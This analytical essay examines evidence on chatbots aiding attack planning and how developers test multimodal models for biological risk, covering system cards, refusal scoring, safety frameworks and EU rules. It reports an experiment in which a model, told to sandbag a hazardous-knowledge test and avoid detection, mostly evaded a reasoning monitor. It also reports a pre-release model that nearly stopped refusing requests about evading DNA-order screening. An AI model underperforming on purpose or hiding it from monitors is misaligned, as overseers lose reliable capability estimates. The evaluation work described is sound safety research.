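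This reasoning is most persuasive against predictions that AI will soon give terrorists entirely new kinds of weapon. It is less persuasive about ordinary planning, because researchers have barely studied how chatbots help with it. Houser and Dong's systematic review of research on terrorism and AI included 28 studies, and only one addressed, in passing, how easier access to information might benefit terrorists. Because there is so little research, the limited evidence is a weak reason for reassurance.

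Saving people time can also let them do things they otherwise couldn't. Suppose a novice would need a year to work out a technique from manuals but would give up after three months. If an AI system cuts the time to two months, she could finish before giving up. Tests that check only whether a model supplies information unavailable elsewhere would miss this effect.

The argument also fits organisations better than it fits individuals such as the Florida suspect. He already used ChatGPT for academic work and to talk about video games, so he didn't have to adopt a new technology to ask it about weapons.

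### Where the analyses disagree

CSIS, like Broekaert and Clarke, agrees with the sceptics that AI has so far helped with planning only incrementally. It calls these capabilities evolutionary and expects them to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. It also expects many of these attackers to keep failing because of practical problems such as stress, inexperience and poor logistics.

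Broekaert and Clarke consider it almost certain that more would-be attackers inspired by the Islamic State will ask chatbots for personalised advice. They think AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately more severe, but that small gains in efficiency can add up. Leaving routine tasks to AI could also give terrorists more time to plan, which might lead to more successful plots.

Broekaert and Clarke differ from the sceptics most clearly on what the small number of documented cases implies. The sceptics argue that governments should not spend too much of their limited resources on dangers that remain mostly hypothetical. Broekaert and Clarke say the small number reflects how little outsiders can see, because governments never discuss many foiled plots in public. This is a good reason not to treat the known cases as the total. But it isn't evidence that the missing cases involved AI,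 because secrecy would hide plots without AI just as well.

There is sharper disagreement about radicalisation. CSIS thinks this may be AI's most socially significant effect, because a chatbot can act as a mentor or confidant over long periods. Sceptics answer that radicalisation is a messy social process and that nobody has yet shown how a chatbot could automate it. Hall's attention to the Windsor case suggests he takes the possibility seriously, but one case can't show how often it happens.

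The Florida messages offer some support to both sides. When the suspect expressed despair, ChatGPT suggested crisis lines and other support. It also answered his questions about past massacres in detail and encouraged him to keep chatting. The messages are not enough to determine whether he would have become more or less dangerous without ChatGPT.

These disagreements have little to do with modality. CSIS discusses generated pictures, voices and video mainly as tools for propaganda and fraud. Its assessment of planning help doesn't distinguish typed questions from photographs, so it doesn't show whether a model that accepts images poses a greater risk.

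### What companies can and cannot see

Companies that run chatbots have the best records of misuse, but each can search only its own accounts and may miss some of them. After OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, she used a second one, which the company discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI also identified the Florida suspect's account after the attack there, and it hasn't said whether its automated systems had flagged the account earlier.

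Threat reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can document that someone misused a modality, but they can't show how common that misuse is, because each company chooses which cases to describe. Even a complete count of banned accounts could be misleading if a company's filters detect misuse in some modalities better than in others.

Suppose 900 users seek harmful help with text alone and another 100 use both text and photographs. If a company's filters catch half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, the company finds 450 text-only users and 10 who sent photographs. Photographs then appear in about 2% of the known cases, although the true share is 10%. To correct the figure, the company would have to estimate how often its filters miss each kind of request.

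Models that people download and run on their own computers leave no central logs. On a server run by Islamic State supporters, Broekaert and Clarke found a user recommending such models because no company could report the questions to the police. Broekaert and Clarke note that these models are often much less capable than the leading commercial ones, but a planner may not need the best model.

On 26 May 2026, CSIS counted the models available to download from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. It found 368,944 models that generate text, 100,333 that turn text into images, 5,670 that turn text into speech and 1,723 that turn text into video. Text models make up 77% of these, but the count doesn't show how much people use each type. It also omits models that take a photograph and answer in text, which are the most relevant to someone planning harm who wants a problem diagnosed.

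Police investigations have different gaps. After a shooting, detectives search the attacker's devices thoroughly, but they have no reason to examine people who asked a model similar questions and then did nothing. Some of those people may have given up because the model refused to help or persuaded them to seek support. Such cases would count in AI's favour, but almost none would become public.

### Whether the chatbot mattered

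As chatbots become more common, they will appear in more case files even if they have no effect on violence. Let $c$ be the share of attackers who used a chatbot and $u$ the share among similar people who attacked nobody. The odds ratio compares them:

$$\text{Odds ratio} = \frac{c/(1-c)}{u/(1-u)}$$

If 60% of attackers and 60% of the comparison group used a chatbot, the odds ratio is 1, and finding a chatbot in most attackers' histories is no evidence that it contributed. If 80% of attackers used one, the odds ratio rises to about 2.7, but loneliness might explain the difference by making people more likely both to use chatbots and to become violent. Similarly, if a third of ordinary users upload photographs, investigators should expect to find them in about a third of attackers' chat histories even if the photographs didn't help the attackers.

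A single case can provide better evidence if it shows that someone was stuck, received specific and correct advice, followed it and then succeeded. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's case comes closest, because she typed a question about the malfunctioning part and ChatGPT suggested a cause. According to the criminal complaint, her alleged adviser said that she used some of her weapon accessories, which included printed parts, in the attack. But the published accounts don't show whether she followed ChatGPT's advice or whether it fixed the fault. To show that image input also helped, investigators would need a case in which a photograph revealed something the person hadn't been able to describe.

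## What developers test before release, and what the rules say about modality

A developer has to estimate the risk before release, without the chat histories that police can search after an attack. It usually publishes its results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether Astra, which accepts text and images, could help a novice create a biological threat. One of the four tests includes images.

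### The four novice-level tests

OpenAI chose these tests because it thinks learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It ran all four tests itself. SecureBio supplied the questions for the virology test, which is the Virology Capabilities Test under another name. The thresholds come from experts' scores. The middle column of scores is calculated from the other two.

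| Test | Input | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as right | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | Text, sometimes an image | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Written questions | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Written questions | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
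| TroubleshootingBench | Written questions | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI adjusted for refusals, so OpenAI treats the model as capable of helping novices. It calls this classification a precaution and says laboratory trials might overturn it. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because models may now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Both are written tests, so if OpenAI retired them without replacing them, half of the remaining novice-level tests would include images.

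The virology score combines questions with and without images, so it doesn't directly show how well Astra interprets pictures. In the July 2026 revision of the test, 62% of the questions need an image. If the 322-question version that OpenAI used has a similar mix, Astra must have answered at least 28% of the image questions correctly, even if it got every text question right. That minimum is above the experts' average of 22.1% but below the 31% threshold. The true figure is probably much higher, and OpenAI could confirm it by publishing the two scores separately.

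### How to count a refusal

Let $a$ be the share of all questions a model answers correctly and $r$ the share it refuses. The three columns of scores in the table are then

$$a \;\le\; \frac{a}{1-r} \;\le\; a+r$$

OpenAI reports the first and last. It counts refusals as correct because someone who got past the refusal might have received a correct answer. This assumption is cautious, but it means that a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jump in some of its reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

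The choice matters most for the tacit knowledge test, where refusals and deliberately incomplete answers made up the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions. Astra scores 63% if these count as wrong, well below the 80% threshold, and 86% if they are excluded. OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o* system card reports 69% for that much older model on what appears to be the same set of questions. Astra's 63% therefore looks like a decline, but it includes the refusals and incomplete answers as errors, and GPT-4o's score had the advantage that OpenAI took the most common of ten answers to each question.

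A model may refuse questions about photographs of laboratory work more often than questions about written descriptions of it. Scoring those refusals as wrong would understate how well the model interprets images, and scoring them as right would overstate it. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for some of its tests of more advanced biology.

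### What outside testers found

SecureBio also tested Astra before its release. With refusals excluded, Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, compared with 52.0% for an early version of GPT-5.5 in April. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a score of about 61%, images included. A chart in the report shows Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September model, at a similar level. Both Astra models scored almost the same on a revised version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of their performance.

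GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points, or ten questions, higher than GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse on two of SecureBio's other biology tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads OpenAI's novice-level results as a slight decline. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed, with no distinct step up in ability.

SecureBio's most important finding was that when it switched off OpenAI's separate biological filters, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in the same test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with filters on had blocked the requests throughout.

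If refusals can nearly disappear between two versions of a model in a single modality, a developer can't assume they will hold in a modality it hasn't retested. OpenAI seems to accept this for images. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an October update to two smaller models, again has a section on vision.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also contributed to the Astra card. Its sections cover the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor its reasoning, so they provide no evidence about troubleshooting from photographs.

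### Which tests use which kinds of input

The next table lists other tests from recent cards and reports. Turner (2026) describes the simulated laboratory test in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research.

| Test | Model | Who ran it | Input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
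| Disallowed requests with pictures | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Text and images |
| Virology Capabilities Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Text and images |
| Advanced biological design | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Genetic and protein data |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Text and code |
| Simulated laboratory automation | GPT-6.2 Astra | Sequitur Research | A simulation; use of images unclear |
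| Conversations with hidden violent intent | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Multi-select virology troubleshooting | GPT-Rosalind-6 | OpenAI | Unclear from the name |

None of these tests uses sound or video, which is unsurprising for models that don't accept them. The virology test in the last row may be the one OpenAI called "multimodal" in September. The new name describes the answer format instead, so it is unclear whether the test still includes images.

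On disallowed requests with pictures, Astra generally gave safe responses more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. Like several academic refusal tests, these tests include no harmless requests, so they don't measure overcaution.

The conversations about violence are closer to real planning. No single message makes the user's intention clear, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI based these tests on situations that resemble real high-risk use. People do send pictures in such situations, as the Florida suspect did, so it would help to know whether the test conversations include any.

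The simulated laboratory test assessed GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to act rather than see, by measuring how much of a laboratory workflow it could carry out alone on harmless organisms. But a simulation provides accurate information about its state, whereas in a real laboratory someone has to notice spills and mislabelled tubes.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also listed multimodal virology among its biological tests, along with trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4 and released the model with stronger safeguards.

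Sound and video matter more for Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon accepts both. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the previous generation "natively multimodal". Yet the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines the biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear domain as one of "information risks". That wording fits a model that supplies facts more closely than it fits one that watches people work and corrects their mistakes.

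### Speech and instructional pictures since GPT-4o

OpenAI examined speech more closely in 2024, when it released GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and sound. The system card listed risks that a text model doesn't have, such as imitating a person's voice without permission or identifying someone from a recording. OpenAI converted written test questions into synthetic speech and found that the model mostly still refused the requests it had refused in text. It also tested whether the model's voice was as persuasive as human voices, and rated the risk from voice as low.

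In its biological test, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse. Participants only answered questions, so the test didn't examine whether spoken guidance would help people do laboratory work. The attempt at Los Alamos to test this ended when the volunteers found the interface distracting.

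OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generation warned that, without safety checks, the feature could provide diagrams and instructions for making weapons. The published results showed how reliably the system blocked disallowed images, but not whether a diagram that got through would help anyone more than the same instructions in words.

The Astra card doesn't address either question, because other OpenAI models provide speech and pictures. Documenting the models separately is sensible, but a user can combine them. For example, a user could have Astra write instructions for a bicycle repair, an image model draw the steps and a voice model read them aloud. All three models could pass their own tests without anyone testing whether the combination teaches a novice better than Astra's text alone.

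### How the companies word their thresholds

All three companies define dangerous abilities by the help a model could give, not by the kind of data it handles. In OpenAI's biology category, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

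The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, Google analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of abilities needed. Interpreting a live camera feed could therefore be part of a level only if Google decides that one of these ways requires it. If text is enough for all of them, the minimum set doesn't include camera interpretation, even if it would make causing harm easier.

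Anthropic's 2025 threshold concerned significant help to people with a basic technical background. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 relies less on such thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports on all its models. If a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must discuss how it affects the latest report.

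Wording that doesn't mention modality covers any kind of input, including kinds that nobody has invented yet, so a company can't avoid a threshold by delivering the same help through a camera. But it also doesn't specify which inputs evaluators should test.

### Whether a new modality triggers new tests

A developer can add a camera or voice feature to a model long after release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, including significant new features, if they mean its earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Live video could qualify, but OpenAI decides whether it does. The company does update its documents when products change, and in late September it added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents built on the same model.

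Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to detecting when models reach dangerous levels "throughout the model lifecycle". This commitment continues after release, but it doesn't automatically require new tests when a model gains a new type of input.

Anthropic's approach depends on comparisons with its earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reaches a similar conclusion about that model. An overall comparison can hide a large gain in one modality. Suppose a new model gains 25 points at diagnosing faults from photographs and loses 3 points on each of nine other skills. Its average across the ten skills falls by 0.2 points, even though it has become much more useful to someone who can send it photographs.

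Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 specifically on chemical and biological weapons and doesn't rely on a simple average, but the example shows why the tests behind an overall judgement should include pictures. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company said its November models had improved at visual tasks and that Fable 5.2 could handle hardware work such as controlling robots. The company also said Fable 5.2's biological safeguards were as robust as the previous version's.

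### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means roughly that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models that don't exceed this threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

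Under point (d) of Annex XIII, the Commission must consider a model's input and output modalities, such as text to text, text to image and multi-modality, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each. It must also consider specific types of input and output, such as biological sequences. The annex's criteria also include the model's size, training data and computation, its benchmark results, and how many business and other users it has.

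Modality is therefore one factor among several in deciding which models face the extra duties. The annex has no rule that more modalities make a model riskier, and it doesn't require developers to test each modality. Article 55, which sets out the duties, requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, but doesn't mention modalities.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use modality at an earlier stage, to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The modality condition concerns outputs, so a model that takes photographs as input and produces text qualifies on the same terms as one that takes only text. Models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing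 speech, are excluded.

The guidelines also affect who has legal duties when someone adds a modality. If the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue. If another company modifies the model, it normally takes on a provider's duties only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵. Teaching a text model to accept images could take far less than that, so a company could change how useful a model is to a novice without taking on those duties.

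The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes closest to a testing rule. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits them to state-of-the-art evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". Under the chapter, evaluators should also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and test the model in the way people are expected to use it.

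This doesn't oblige a signatory to run every test in every modality, because the signatory can argue that a modality isn't relevant to a given risk. But a text-only test would be hard to defend for a threat model in which a novice photographs failed steps. Relevance depends on the threat model, so a company that doesn't consider photos there will not find them relevant when it designs its tests.

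### Do text tests set an upper bound?

One argument against testing every modality is that written tests already measure the most a model could contribute, because other modalities can only make the task harder. An expert who writes a troubleshooting question includes every relevant detail in the right terms. A model that can't solve the problem from that description is unlikely to do better from a blurred photograph.

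The argument is reasonable about a model's knowledge but not about uplift. Suppose a model gives a correct diagnosis 80% of the time from an expert's description and 50% of the time from a novice's photograph, which is consistent with the argument. Suppose also that the novice's own written description includes the crucial detail only 30% of the time, and that the model fails without it. She then gets a correct diagnosis 24% of the time with text (0.3 × 0.8) and 50% with the photograph, so the photograph roughly doubles her chance of a correct diagnosis without any change in the model's knowledge.

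A low bound would still be reassuring, as Ho and Berg argue about benchmarks in general, but today's scores are too high to provide one. The bound also isn't strict, because even a careful description can leave out a detail in the picture.

In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound", but in the Astra card it calls its evaluations a lower bound on potential capabilities. The two statements are compatible because maximum effort gives roughly the best result for the set-up tested, while a different set-up could do better, such as one with better tools, more training, or a camera that someone uses in the middle of a task.

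A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. This adversarial experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without instructions, but it does mean that a low text score is a reliable bound only if the model performed as well as it could.

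### What testing every modality would cost

With text, images, sound and video, there are 15 possible combinations of input. An evaluator who tested each one with four versions of the safeguards would have to run every test 60 times. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after receiving GPT-6.2 Astra, and its final report a week after receiving the updated versions. That was probably too little time to test every combination well.

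Testing requires filming real mistakes, recording speakers with different accents in noisy rooms, and paying experts to mark the answers, which together may cost more than computing time. Converting written questions into synthetic speech, as OpenAI did in 2024, is much cheaper, but the result lacks the noise and hesitation that might cause errors.

Evaluators could save time with a screening test that presents the same questions in two modalities and counts how many results change. If 15% of 322 questions change between right and wrong, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting an overall accuracy gap of six percentage points. For modalities with a small gap, evaluators could then rely mostly on the text results, leaving more time to test the others. The screening would need to include novices' descriptions as well as experts'.

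Some tests are also more likely than others to change a decision. Astra is already rated High in biology, so another test showing that it can help novices from photographs would not raise its level. The next level covers helping experts develop new threats and working without a person. OpenAI's tests for that level use genetic and protein data, and Astra stayed below every threshold. For a model like this, it is more useful to test whether refusals and filters work on pictures, speech and video.

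If a model falls just below High on written tests, the developer may be about to release it with weaker safeguards, and a camera could make it useful to a novice. A capability test with photographs, or a small human trial on a harmless proxy task, would be far more useful for this model than for one that already has the strongest protections.
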